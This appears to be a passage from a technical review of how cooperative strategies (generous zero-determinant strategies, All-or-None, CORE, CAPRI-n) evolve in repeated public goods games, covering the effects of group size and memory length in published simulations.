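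### Games in which taking turns pays best

If u + v is greater than 1, two players get higher payoffs by taking turns to defect than by always cooperating. With u = 2 and v = 3, for example, each player gets a payoff of 1 from full cooperation and an average of 3 from alternating. Generous strategies and WSLS both lead to full cooperation, so neither can reach the maximum. Nowak's success in Prisoner's Dilemmas of this kind is evidence for strategies that alternate.

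In the Snowdrift game, memory-one populations often fail to find such strategies. Players can share the roles of cooperator and defector in two ways. SWAP players exchange roles every round, using (1/2, 0; 1, 1/2), while HOLD players keep the same roles for long periods, using (1/2, 1; 0, 1/2). Both earn the maximum on average, but HOLD is unstable unless the two roles have equal payoffs. If the defector's payoff is higher, players do better by never volunteering to cooperate. In the example, the strategy (0, 1; 0, 0) can replace HOLD, but two players who use it spend about half their time in mutual defection and earn only 1.5 each.

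SWAP cannot invade once such strategies are established, which Nowak calls the Hold-trap. Random starting populations tend to fall into this trap because HOLD initially earns more than SWAP, by about 0.04 × (u + v) per round against random memory-one strategies. Populations that start with SWAP strategies keep the maximum payoff in all these games, so memory-one players can sustain the best outcome even in games where random starting populations fail to reach it. With two rounds of memory, populations avoid the trap because many versions of both HOLD and SWAP are stable and earn the maximum.

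## Evolution in larger groups

Three simulation studies of larger groups reached different conclusions about the effect of group size, mostly because they used different games and different sets of strategies. Hilbe and colleagues found that cooperation breaks down as groups grow. Pinheiro and colleagues found that All-or-None (AoN) prevails at every group size from two to ten. Chen and colleagues found that generous strategies resist invasion in groups of up to five, but not in groups of ten.

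### Five zero-determinant strategies

Hilbe and colleagues first simulated a population of 100 with at most five strategies: ALLD, ALLC, pTFT, an extortioner and a generous strategy. The extortioner and the generous strategy both had a slope of 0.8. The simulations used the public goods game with r = 2 and c = 1, strong selection (β = 10) and a mutation rate of 0.001. Everyone defected at the start.

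In groups of four, cooperation did not emerge when ALLD and the generous strategy were the only options. Adding either the extortioner or pTFT allowed generous players to take over. With all five strategies, ALLC drifted into the generous population, defectors returned, and the cycle began again. In groups of eight, only defectors and extortioners spread.

The payoff formula for groups of ZD players explains these results. The next table shows the probability that a single mutant takes over a population of 100 under the same conditions when errors are very rare.

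| Mutant and resident | Groups of four | Groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Generous player among defectors | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Extortioner among defectors | 1% | 1% |
| pTFT player among defectors | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| Generous player among extortioners | 66% | practically 0 |
| Generous player among pTFT players | 99% | 99% |
| ALLC player among generous players | 1% | 1% |
| Defector among ALLC players | 99% | over 99% |
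| Defector among generous players | practically 0 | 90% |
| Extortioner among generous players | practically 0 | 51% |

In groups of four, a lone generous player among defectors earns −0.11, and generous players do better than defectors only once they make up about 60 per cent of the population. Extortioners earn the same as defectors, so they can spread by drift. pTFT players do slightly better than either, because they earn nothing in a group with a defector but half the payoff of full cooperation in a group of their own kind.

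Generous players then replace pTFT players easily. One generous member is enough to bring a group of pTFT players to full cooperation, so generous players always earn 1, whereas pTFT players earn 1 only when their group includes a generous player.

Whether generous players can replace extortioners depends on group size. If the two strategies have the same slope and the population is large, a generous player's advantage is the same in every mixture:

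(rc − c) × [(1 + κ)/n − κ],

where κ is the weight (n−1)(1−s)/(1 + (n−1)s) from the payoff formula. With s = 0.8 and r = 2, the advantage is 0.12 in groups of four, zero in groups of six and −0.06 in groups of eight. It is positive exactly when s is above 1 − 1/(n−1), which is also the condition for resisting a lone defector. Generous players therefore lose their route into the population at the same group size at which they lose their protection against defectors. This agrees with the simulations, in which generous players were the most common type only in groups of fewer than six.

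In groups of eight, generous players can still get in after pTFT has spread, but the next defector to appear will probably replace them.

The group size at which generosity fails depends on the strategy's slope. A generous strategy with a slope of 0.9 resists a lone defector in groups of up to eleven. Hilbe and colleagues write that other extortionate or generous strategies would not change their main conclusions. That is true of the general trend, but simulations with a single generous strategy can't show whether a stricter one would have evolved in the groups of eight.

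### All memory-one strategies

Hilbe and colleagues then allowed every memory-one strategy. They introduced ten million random mutants one at a time into a population of 100, with r = 2.4 and β = 1. In small groups, average payoffs were close to 1.4, the payoff of full cooperation, but they dropped sharply as groups grew.

By the nearest-1-per-cent measure, selection favoured the generous strategy with slope 0.8 only in small groups, while ALLD and the extortioner became more successful in larger ones. The population spent more than 20 per cent of its time near AoN when groups had fewer than five members, and 12 per cent when they had seven.

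The 12 per cent is still twelve times the neutral value, but it probably overstates how often these populations behaved like AoN players, because the nearest 1 per cent includes ALLD in groups of this size. The result for generosity is also hard to interpret, because defectors could invade the reference strategy. In groups of seven, a generous strategy is stable only if its slope is above 0.83. The fall in average payoffs is better evidence, since it shows that no memory-one strategy kept these larger groups cooperating most of the time.

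AoN became less common even though it is a Nash equilibrium at r = 2.4 for every group size. In groups of seven, a lone defector among AoN players earns 1.03, well below their 1.4. But once about a dozen of the 100 players defect, many groups contain a defector, and defectors start to earn more than AoN players. If errors are negligible, a single ALLD mutant takes over an AoN population in groups of seven with a probability of about 1.2 per cent, slightly above the 1 per cent for a neutral mutant. In groups of four, the probability is only about one in 20,000.

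### All-or-None among deterministic rules

Pinheiro and colleagues also used a population of 100 with β = 1 and rare mutations, but they set r = 0.85n and the error rate to 5 per cent, and included only the deterministic rules that respond to the total number of contributors.

At every group size from two to ten, the population mostly used rules that cooperate after unanimous rounds. The usual response to rounds with intermediate numbers of contributors was defection, but fewer of these responses were clearly dominant in larger groups. Pinheiro and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of errors per round. Another likely reason is that AoN groups seldom use some of these responses. In a cooperating group of ten, four or more players err in only about one round in a thousand, so the response to a round with five or six contributors has little effect on payoffs.

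They also varied the error rate in groups of five. Cooperation after unanimous rounds remained dominant up to an error rate of about 20 per cent. For error rates between 1 and 10 per cent, selection for defection was strongest after rounds with exactly one defector or exactly one contributor, the outcomes that a single mistake produces in an AoN group. Above 10 per cent, the looser version of AoN prevailed.

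AoN can be the most common strategy without producing much cooperation. With an error rate of 5 per cent, AoN players in a long game cooperate in 86 per cent of moves in pairs, 75 per cent in groups of five and 59 per cent in groups of ten. The high levels of cooperation that Pinheiro and colleagues report are for groups of five without errors.

The rules did include serious competitors, the threshold strategies of earlier models, but AoN was more successful. Pinheiro and colleagues point out that when players make errors, ALLC can drift into populations of threshold players but not of AoN players.

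However, the list excludes pTFT and all stable generous ZD strategies, so AoN never had to compete with them. Generous strategies are missing only because the rules are deterministic, since the total can give them enough information. If the convergence factor is

φ = (n−1) / (c[1 + (n−1)s]),

a ZD player's probability of cooperating depends only on the total number of contributors. In the group of four with r = 2 and s = 0.8, the generous strategy of this kind is:

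| Contributors in the last round | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of cooperating | 1 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

### Generous strategies against random mutants

Chen and colleagues tested generous strategies directly. They set r to 0.75n and the error rate to 0.1 per cent, then counted how many random memory-one mutants a generous population could withstand. At each group size they tried two strategies, which have the following slopes in the notation used here:

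| Group size n | Stable slopes | Stricter strategy | More lenient strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | above 0 | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| 3 | above 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 5 | above 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 10 | above 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

Generous populations of medium or large size withstood more than N mutants, the neutral value, in groups of two, three and five, but fewer than N in groups of ten. The stricter strategy always did better than the more lenient one. Results were similar when generous mutants had to invade random residents.

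The stricter strategy's failure in groups of ten is surprising because its slope is just above the limit. A contest between generous players and ALLD alone helps to explain it. Chen and colleagues kept the slope at 0.91 and varied the population size. Generous players outnumbered defectors once the population reached 3 in the two-player game, 5 in groups of three and 12 in groups of five. In groups of ten, generous players lost at every population size from 10 to 1,000.

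In a group of ten with r = 7.5, a lone defector earns 6.29, slightly less than the 6.5 it would get from full cooperation. Its nine generous co-players fall to 5.36 each. The defector is therefore worse off than the residents in other groups, but the penalty is small compared with the damage it causes. As defectors spread, more and more generous players share a group with one. The generous strategy does better than ALLD only while its share of a large population is above a critical value:

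| Group size n, with r = 0.75n | Critical share of generous players |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 28% |
| 10 | 63% |

Averaged across all mixtures, generous players earn 0.24 more than defectors in groups of five but 0.02 less in groups of ten. With rare mutations, a large population playing in groups of ten therefore spends most of its time at ALLD. A generous strategy can be a Nash equilibrium in a group of ten and still lose to ALLD over the long run, as AoN can at a low multiplication factor.

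Chen and colleagues also found that selection favours extortioners in groups of ten, whatever the population size, and that harsher extortioners do better. They suggest that an extortioner in a large group can exploit more people at once. But at r = 7.5, the harsher of their two extortioners enforces a slope of 0.855, almost the same as ALLD's 0.852. This extortioner is practically a permanent defector, so its success is weak evidence about extortion as a separate strategy. By the same reasoning, the more lenient generous strategy is practically ALLC.

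### How the value of a contribution changes with group size

The ratio r/n is the amount each group member receives when somebody contributes 1. If r is constant, more people share a fixed total benefit as the group grows, as when fishers divide the gain from one person's restraint. If r/n is constant, new members benefit without reducing what the others get, as with a warning system that protects everyone in an area.

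This difference strongly affects AoN. The next table shows what share of a large population must use AoN before it does better than ALLD, assuming negligible errors and long games.

| Group size n | Critical share of AoN, r = 2.4 | Critical share of AoN, r = 0.85n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38% | 31% |
| 4 | 66% | 40% |
| 5 | 78% | 46% |
| 7 | 88% | 56% |
| 10 | 93% | 65% |

In a population of 100 with β = 1 and groups of seven, an ALLD mutant has practically no chance of replacing AoN at r = 0.85n, compared with a 1.2 per cent chance at r = 2.4. A single AoN mutant takes over a population of defectors with a probability of roughly one in 4,000 at r = 0.85n, but practically never at r = 2.4. So AoN's persistence in one study is compatible with its decline in the other.

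Generous strategies benefit much less from keeping r/n constant as groups grow. Their stability limit does not depend on r, but the range of possible slopes, which runs from the slope of ALLC up to 1, does. If ALLC's slope is not negative, the stable share of this range is exactly r/n. At r = 2.4, this share falls from 80 per cent in groups of three to 34 per cent in groups of seven, while at r = 0.75n it is always 75 per cent. But the range shrinks towards 1 as groups grow. The remaining stable strategies are close to pTFT, and the results for groups of ten show that they can be stable without lasting long.

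Hilbe and colleagues accept that AoN can remain successful if r grows with the group, but they consider such growth unrealistic for many problems, including the management of common resources. For those problems, they conclude that repeated interaction alone does not sustain cooperation in large groups. This conclusion is reasonable for a constant r but does not apply to public goods that more people can use at no extra cost.

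Group size still has some effect when r/n is held constant. Chen, Wu and colleagues simulated all memory-one strategies in groups of two, five and ten in *State-clustering method of payoff computation in repeated multiplayer games* (2021). Merging equivalent outcomes cut the computing time for ten-player games from at least two weeks to seven hours. The population size was 100, β was 1, the error rate was 1 per cent, and each of ten runs introduced a million mutants.

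Cooperation increased with r/n at every group size, but at different rates. Larger groups cooperated more when r/n was low, and smaller groups cooperated more when it was high. The result for low values arises partly because, at a fixed r/n, r increases with group size. At r/n = 0.6, for example, r is only 1.2 in a pair, too low for AoN to be stable, but it is 6 in a group of ten. At high values of r/n, contributing is worthwhile for the group at every size, and the disadvantages of large groups probably matter more. In large groups, at least one member makes a mistake in more of the rounds, and a cooperative strategy needs a larger share of the population before it can spread.

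The same simulations provide some evidence about which strategies residents used. On average, residents were likely to cooperate after rounds in which most players had done the same thing, and likely to defect after more evenly divided rounds. This pattern resembles AoN, but Chen and colleagues found that the average strategy was closer in Euclidean distance to a generous ZD strategy than to AoN, especially in large groups.

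The distances are weak evidence for generosity. Without selection, the average strategy would cooperate with probability one half in every situation. That average is farther from AoN, and from every other deterministic strategy, than from any strategy with intermediate probabilities. A generous ZD strategy would therefore be closer to the average than AoN is, even if selection had no effect.

The average strategy cooperated more after full defection than after a divided round. A population of stable generous players would not do this, because such players become steadily more likely to cooperate as more of their co-players cooperate. The pattern suggests that many residents behaved somewhat like AoN players, although an average over time can also combine several quite different strategies.

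### Populations with several strategies

The simulations of the full memory-one space in groups assume that a population contains at most two strategies at a time. Nowak found that pairs cooperated at very high costs only in large populations with many new mutants. The five-strategy simulations of Hilbe and colleagues allowed several strategies to coexist, but their population of 100 had only about one new mutant every ten generations. So it is unclear how much of the breakdown in groups would remain in large, diverse populations.

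*Partial exploiters sustain cooperation* shows how much a mixture of strategies can matter. Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026) simulated 250 groups of 3 to 16 members over 50,000 generations. Players could be unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors, conditional cooperators who match the average contribution of the others, or "hump-shaped" contributors. A hump-shaped contributor matches the others up to about half of the full contribution, then gives less as they give more. About 10 per cent of participants in public goods experiments behave this way.

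Most of the results concern public goods that resemble a group hunt, in which contributions produce little until they reach a threshold. For a fairly steep threshold, the outcomes were:

| Group size | Most common strategy | Its share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Conditional cooperation | 96% |
| 12 | Hump-shaped | 56% |
| 16 | Unconditional defection | 49% |

In the groups of 16, players made only about 5 per cent of possible contributions. Defectors already prevailed in groups of nine without the hump-shaped strategy, but with it cooperation lasted in groups of up to about 13, where players using that strategy made up roughly 55 per cent of the population and unconditional cooperators 24 per cent.

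The two strategies can coexist because each does well when it is rare. A group of only hump-shaped players never passes the threshold, but adding one unconditional cooperator always lifts the group past it, so the cooperator gains more from contributing than it gives up. Once there are many cooperators, hump-shaped players profit by contributing less. In the mathematical analysis of groups of 12 with a sharp threshold, neither defectors nor conditional cooperators could invade this mixture.

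These results do not bear directly on AoN, which was not among the four strategies. The hump-shaped strategy is close to the opposite of AoN, since it contributes most when the others make about half of their possible contributions. Of the four, the conditional cooperator is the closest to a strategy discussed here, pTFT. It declined in larger groups even though the payoff of full cooperation rose in proportion to group size, which agrees with the finding that generous strategies do poorly in larger groups even when r/n is held constant.

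Otsubo and colleagues also found that hump-shaped players increased cooperation when the public good was linear, as in the public goods game. These players then coexisted mainly with conditional cooperators and some unconditional cooperators. An exploitative strategy can therefore help sustain cooperation in a mixed population, which simulations with a single resident strategy cannot show.

Other recent work on new reciprocal strategies still focuses on two-player games. *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a strategy that cooperates once the players' actions have matched often enough, and extends it to three-player games.

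### One fixed player among learners

Press and Dyson considered a fixed player facing a learner, and Hilbe and colleagues also extended this setting to groups. One player kept the same ZD strategy throughout, while the others could switch among the five strategies from the earlier simulations. At each step, one of these learners tried a different strategy and was more likely to keep it if it gave a higher payoff. The game again had r = 2, and each simulation ran for 100,000 steps.

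In small groups, the other players tended to become cooperative if the fixed player used pTFT, extortion or generosity, and selfish if the fixed player always cooperated or always defected. Fixed players with steeper slopes generally earned more, and pTFT, which has the steepest slope possible, earned the most. Press and Dyson's extortioner could expect to earn more than a fair player against a single learning opponent, but in groups the fair strategy did better, probably because the learners have to cooperate with one another as well as with the fixed player.

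The fixed player's influence declines quickly as the group grows. Suppose everyone except the fixed player and one learner always cooperates. The next table shows what the learner earns by always defecting. The learner would earn 1 in every case by cooperating.

| Group size n | Defector's payoff if the fixed player uses ALLC | Defector's payoff if the fixed player uses pTFT |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
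| 4 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 1.75 | 1.71 |

In a group of three, a single pTFT player removes the whole gain from defecting. In a group of eight, the pTFT player still cooperates in six sevenths of the rounds, which barely reduces the defector's payoff. Defection would become unprofitable only if the other learners reciprocated too.

In the simulations, the fixed player's payoff also fell as the group grew, whatever strategy it used. In groups of eight, the learners ended up with much the same mix of strategies unless the fixed player always cooperated. In that case, its co-players favoured ALLD at every group size.

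## All-or-None rules with longer memory

When the stability condition for All-or-None (AoN) holds, a lone deviator gains nothing, however many rounds it remembers. But a mutant's chance of taking over also depends on how mutants treat one another, and mutants that remember only one round find it hard to exploit AoN players while cooperating with each other. Most of the simulations that favoured AoN allowed only players with one-round memory, so its success may depend on its rivals' short memories. Longer memory could also help AoN by allowing longer punishments.

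### Three requirements

Two players who remember three rounds already have about 1.8 × 10^19 deterministic rules to choose from, too many to search. Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, therefore began with three properties that a cooperative strategy ought to have:

- Mutual cooperation: players who use the strategy keep cooperating after everyone has cooperated.
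- Error correction: after any history, a group of such players needs at most k + 1 rounds to return to full cooperation.
- Retaliation: a player who cooperated while a co-player defected then defects for at least k rounds.

ALLC does not retaliate, while Tit-for-Tat and Grim do not correct errors. Hilbe and colleagues proved that any strategy with all three properties is equivalent to AoN_k, which cooperates only if all group members took the same action as one another in each of the last k rounds. Strategies are equivalent if they respond the same way to every history that keeps recurring when errors are rare. AoN_1 is the one-round rule, which for pairs is Win-Stay Lose-Shift (WSLS).

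This result depends heavily on the retaliation requirement, which excludes generous players because they sometimes forgive a defection at once. It also excludes players who wait a round before punishing. The proof therefore doesn't show that either strategy would do worse than AoN_k.

### Longer punishment and its price

A permanent defector among n − 1 AoN_k players exploits them once and then waits k rounds for them to cooperate again. The defector earns rc(n−1)/n in one round out of every k + 1, so defection does not pay if

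r − 1 ≥ r(n−1)/(n(k+1)).

Hilbe and colleagues write the condition differently. They require k to be at least the gain from a single defection divided by the loss from one round of punishment. In the public goods game, the gain is c − rc/n and the loss is rc − c, which gives

k ≥ (n−r)/(n(r−1)).

The two inequalities are the same when multiplied out. In the donation game, the condition becomes b/c ≥ (k+1)/k. Hilbe and colleagues also prove that no other deviation increases a player's payoff, even after histories that only errors can produce.

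With enough memory, AoN can therefore be stable in any public goods game with r above 1. However, longer punishments make errors more costly. Zhang, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas*, derived the cooperation rate of a group of AoN_k players:

ε + (1 − 2ε)[(1−ε)^n + ε^n]^k.

The group intends to cooperate only if, in each of the last k rounds, either no one erred or everyone did, so the cooperation rate depends mainly on the product nk. The table gives the smallest r at which AoN_k is stable, followed by the cooperation rate when players err in 1 per cent of their moves.

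| Rounds remembered, k | Pairs | Groups of five | Groups of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 and 97% | 1.67 and 94% | 1.82 and 90% |
| 2 | 1.20 and 95% | 1.36 and 90% | 1.43 and 81% |
| 5 | 1.09 and 90% | 1.15 and 77% | 1.18 and 60% |
| 10 | 1.05 and 81% | 1.08 and 60% | 1.09 and 37% |

Generous strategies can deter defectors at a low r without extra memory. One slip in an AoN_k group leads to nk + 1 defections. When k is exactly at its limit, this number equals (n−1)/(r−1), which is also the minimum for a stable generous strategy with φ = 1/c. For five players and r = 1.1, AoN needs a memory of eight rounds, and each slip leads to 41 defections. A generous strategy at its stability limit needs a memory of one round, and each slip leads to 40 defections on average.

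Hilbe and colleagues similarly note that, in pairs, a player who always reciprocates cooperation and forgives a defection with probability 1/(k+1) punishes a defector for k rounds on average and resists ALLD at the same benefit-to-cost ratio as AoN_k. In their view, AoN_k has the advantage that unconditional cooperators cannot drift into its population.

### Evolution with two rounds of memory

Hilbe and colleagues checked all 65,536 deterministic memory-two rules for two-player games, with an error rate of 1 per cent and benefit-to-cost ratios between 1 and 10. Only 11 sustain full cooperation as a strict Nash equilibrium, in which every alternative on the list earns less. Four are equivalent to AoN_2 and need a ratio of about 1.53. Another four are equivalent to WSLS and need about 2.04. The other three are versions of WSLS that punish a round late. Other equilibria lead to permanent defection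 or to alternation between full cooperation and full defection. The list includes no generous strategies because it covers only deterministic rules.

Their evolutionary simulations also allowed intermediate probabilities. They introduced ten million random mutants into a population of 100, with β = 1 and an error rate of 0.1 per cent. Among memory-two players, cooperation rose sharply once the benefit-to-cost ratio passed 1.5, where AoN_2 becomes stable. Memory-one players cooperated substantially only above a ratio of 2. At a ratio of 3, the most common strategy in each of ten runs almost always cooperated when both players had cooperated in every remembered round, and was more likely to cooperate if the players' recent actions had matched. Memory-two populations resembled AoN_2 more than WSLS, although WSLS was available and would have been stable.

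Longer memory helped much less when players remembered only how often each of them had cooperated, not in which rounds. Cooperation was not substantially higher with up to three rounds of this kind of memory than with one. AoN_2 players need to know whether their actions matched in each round, and they cannot work this out from totals alone. If each player defected once in the last two rounds, they may have defected in the same round or in different rounds.

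### Small groups and long memories

Stewart and Plotkin asked how many cooperative strategies are robust, whatever form they take. In their model, players remember how often they and their co-players cooperated in the last m rounds. Stewart and Plotkin randomly sampled strategies that sustain full cooperation and measured the share that resists every mutant that does not sustain it. They did the same for strategies that sustain full defection. As groups grew, the volume of robust cooperative strategies shrank relative to that of robust defecting ones. In pairs, longer memory increased this relative volume.

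They argue that memory matters because a player who remembers more rounds can respond more effectively to rare deviations. This helps cooperators more than defectors, since a defecting population punishes a rare cooperator just by continuing to defect.

An earlier version of the paper, *Small games and long memories promote cooperation* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2014), contains the full robustness condition. It assumes strong selection, under which a mutant that starts at a disadvantage soon disappears. For a generous zero-determinant (ZD) strategy, the condition reduces to

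s ≥ 1 − 1/(n−1) + 1/(N−1).

This is the stability limit for a lone deviator plus a small correction for population size. In a population of 100, the slope must be at least 0.01 in pairs and 0.76 in groups of five. Strategies outside the ZD family can also be robust by punishing particular outcomes, which Stewart and Plotkin call contingent punishment. The condition multiplies the effect of this punishment by (N−n)/(N−1), so the punishment contributes less in larger groups.

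They then let memory evolve along with strategies in a population of ten, with r = 1.2. When individuals played in pairs, memory lengthened, cooperators replaced defectors, and the average payoff rose five- to tenfold. When all ten played in one group, memory reached only two rounds after 50,000 generations, and defectors stayed in the majority.

The contrast mixes the effects of group size and population size. When the group is the whole population, contingent punishment has no effect on robustness, because it hurts everyone the defector competes with. The low r also makes the larger game harder, since the condition for AoN_k at r = 1.2 requires two rounds of memory in pairs but five in groups of ten.

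Longer memory evolved in two-player games even though it gives no advantage against a robust resident strategy. Stewart and Plotkin found that long-memory mutants were better at invading strategies that are not robust. An intermediate memory length evolved even when memory substantially reduced payoffs.

However, players may lack an individual incentive to use a longer memory, so the choice of how much to remember can be a social dilemma too. Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022) found in *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* that players with a more complex set of strategies often lose out to players with a simpler one, although everyone does best if all use the complex set.

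*Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (Sun, Su and Wang, 2025) offers a general way to compare memory lengths in two-player games. It assumes weak selection and rare mutation, and calculates the benefit-to-cost ratio above which a population cooperates more than half the time. This ratio depends on a number that describes the population's network of interactions and on an indicator, L, that describes the set of available strategies. In a large well-mixed population, the ratio is close to L.

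For deterministic strategies in infinite games without errors, L is 5 if players remember only the co-player's last move and about 2.2 if they also remember their own. It keeps falling as memory lengthens, so cooperation becomes easier. Shorter memories do better in short games because players have too little history to use longer ones. With any errors, the deterministic rules that respond only to the co-player's last move lose all their advantage over a one-shot game. L describes a set of strategies, so we cannot tell from it whether AoN or a generous strategy is responsible for the cooperation.

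### When memory lengths differ

AoN_k players cooperate well with copies of themselves but not with AoN players who have a different memory length. Suppose an AoN_1 player meets an AoN_2 player and one of them defects by mistake. Both defect in the next round. AoN_1 then cooperates, but AoN_2 defects because it needs a second matching round. This mismatch makes both defect again, and the pattern repeats until an error produces two matching rounds in a row. If errors are rare, both players cooperate only a third of the time. If the two memory lengths differ by more than one round, recovery takes several errors close together and the pair hardly ever cooperates.

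The player with the longer memory benefits from this failure. With b = 3 and c = 1, AoN_2 earns 1.67 against AoN_1, which earns 0.33, while each earns 2 against its own kind. In a large population, AoN_2 does better than AoN_1 once it makes up more than a sixth of the population, whereas defectors would have to make up more than half. Because a sixth is below the one-third threshold, weak selection favours AoN_2 taking over an AoN_1 population, even though AoN_1 (WSLS) is a Nash equilibrium when b/c = 3.

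Longer memory helps only up to a point. Zhang, Wu and Wang (2024) let the AoN_k strategies with k from 1 to 50 compete in pairs, using the conventional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. AoN_16 was the most common. Strategies with shorter memories were too easy to exploit, and those with much longer memories lost too much to their own errors. The best length depends on the error rate, the payoffs and the competitors, so 16 is specific to this setup.

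Zhang, Wu and Wang also designed a more tolerant variant, adaptive coordination (ADCO). It starts like AoN_k, but after enough further matching rounds it overlooks a single mismatch and keeps cooperating. ADCO took over almost completely in contests with ten classic strategies and with 1,296 memory-one strategies. Before ADCO joined the first contest, a generous version of Tit-for-Tat was the most common strategy, at 47 per cent. A co-player who defected only while ADCO was being tolerant could exploit it, but they note that none of the competitors could.

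Zhang and colleagues proposed the coordinated reciprocity strategy (CORE) in 2025, partly to make players with different thresholds compatible. A CORE player keeps a consistency index that starts at 0 and cooperates only when it has reached a threshold θ*. The index changes after each round as follows:

- If the two players took the same action, it rises by one, up to θ*.
- If their actions differed while the index was below θ*, it falls by one, but not below 0.
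- If their actions differed while the index was at θ*, it returns to 0.

AoN_k corresponds to an index that returns to 0 after every mismatch. The table shows how two CORE players with thresholds of 2 and 3 recover after a mistake has set both indices to 0.

| Round | Index, θ* = 2 | Index, θ* = 3 | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Both defect |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Both defect |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | The first cooperates, the second defects |
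| 4 | 0 | 1 | Both defect |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | Both defect |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | Both cooperate |

The mismatch in round 3 lowers the second player's index by only one point, so the two players reach their thresholds together. AoN_2 and AoN_3 would both start again and repeat the first three rounds. CORE does not solve the problem for every pair, though. With thresholds of 1 and 2, a mismatch returns both indices to 0, and the players stay out of step until another error.

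CORE also cooperates more with itself than AoN_k does when k = θ*, because an error during recovery does not force the players to start again. Its equilibrium condition, θ* ≥ c/(b−c), is the same as AoN_k's in pairs.

Zhang and colleagues added CORE to populations with all 16 deterministic memory-one rules or all 65,536 memory-two rules. Cooperation had been low in these populations, but it rose considerably when θ* was 8 or more. The paper gives the benefit-to-cost ratio for these runs as 1.2 in the text and 2 in a figure caption. The difference matters because AoN_2 is stable at a ratio of 2 but not at 1.2. CORE also did better than 241 strategies from a public software library when the ratio was at least 1.4.

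These contests do not show that CORE's way of counting is better than AoN's, because CORE could punish for many rounds while its memory-one and memory-two rivals mostly could not. Against AoN_5, the outcome depended on the length of the punishment. CORE did better than AoN_5 when its threshold was above 5 and worse when it was below 5.

### Friendly rivals

WSLS players and generous players both let a permanent defector earn more than they do. A friendly rival never earns less than a co-player in the long run, yet it cooperates fully with players using the same strategy when errors are rare. Such a strategy is a Nash equilibrium at any r above 1. A deviator cannot earn more than the other members, and the group's average cannot exceed rc − c, so the deviator cannot earn more than rc − c.

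Friendly rivals need more than one round of memory when players make errors. A strategy must remember at least n rounds in a group of n, according to *Seven rules to avoid the tragedy of the commons* (2018). Murase and Baek (2021), in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, constructed one, CAPRI-n, that remembers 2n − 1 rounds. Its name comes from its five rules:

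- Cooperate after a round of full cooperation.
- Accept punishment by cooperating if you have defected at least as often as everyone else since the last full cooperation.
- Punish by defecting if someone has defected more often than you since then.
- Recover by cooperating if the last full cooperation is beyond memory but all players except one cooperated in the last round.
- In all other cases, defect.

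The first three rules apply only while the players' numbers of defections within memory differ by less than n.

A player who defects by mistake cooperates in the next round while the others defect. Everyone has then defected once, and full cooperation resumes. One slip therefore leads to only n defections. With five players and r = 1.1, that is five defections, compared with 41 for AoN_8. CAPRI-n can deter defection with so little lost cooperation because the player who defected compensates the others, whereas AoN makes everyone defect together.

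CAPRI-n's weakness is that it can recover very slowly from several errors close together. If a group falls into full defection, it stays there until all players except one cooperate by mistake in the same round. At an error rate of one in 10,000, this takes about 5,000 rounds on average in pairs but about 250 billion in groups of four. Murase and Baek found that CAPRI-n groups of four cooperate 97.8 per cent of the time at this error rate. The formula for AoN_k gives 99.7 per cent for AoN players with the same seven rounds of memory.

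CAPRI-n can repeatedly exploit AoN_k players if k is below 2n − 2, which includes WSLS in pairs and AoN_1 to AoN_3 in groups of three. When Murase and Baek added CAPRI-n to the deterministic memory-one rules, it became common at every benefit and population size they tried. In groups of three, it displaced nearly every other strategy at moderate benefits and population sizes. In pairs, WSLS resisted displacement better as benefits and populations grew. WSLS cannot replace CAPRI-2 directly, but (1, 1; 1, 0) can spread by drift, and WSLS can then invade.

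These contests gave only one strategy a long memory. Murase and Baek (2023), in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, instead compared populations whose players, interacting in pairs, could use any deterministic memory-one rule with populations whose players could use any deterministic memory-three rule. In well-mixed populations, memory length made little difference. Cooperation depended mainly on the benefit and the population size, and friendly rivals made up only about one in a thousand of the population. Fewer than one in two million deterministic rules with exactly three rounds of memory are friendly rivals, so they are rare among possible mutants. At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.5, cooperation remained difficult even though AoN_3 is stable there, because other memory-three strategies can replace it.

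Longer memory reduced cooperation in some cases. With a ratio of 6 and a population of eight, memory-one players cooperated almost all the time and memory-three players about 80 per cent of the time. Murase and Baek attribute this to the strategies that compete with WSLS. According to *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, the deterministic memory-one rules that earn more than WSLS in a direct match cooperate with copies of themselves at most half the time, so they lose their advantage as they spread. Some memory-three strategies, such as CAPRI, can exploit WSLS and still cooperate with one another. WSLS was easier to replace when Murase and Baek added memory-three mutants to the simulation.

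Memory made a much larger difference when they divided the population into a thousand separate pairs. Each player interacted only with their partner but occasionally imitated players in other pairs. A strategy had to avoid losing to its partner and earn enough to attract imitators elsewhere. With one round of memory, WSLS and defectors coexisted. With three rounds, cooperation was close to 100 per cent even when the benefit of cooperation was low, and friendly rivals were the most common strategies unless mutations were very rare compared with imitation between pairs.
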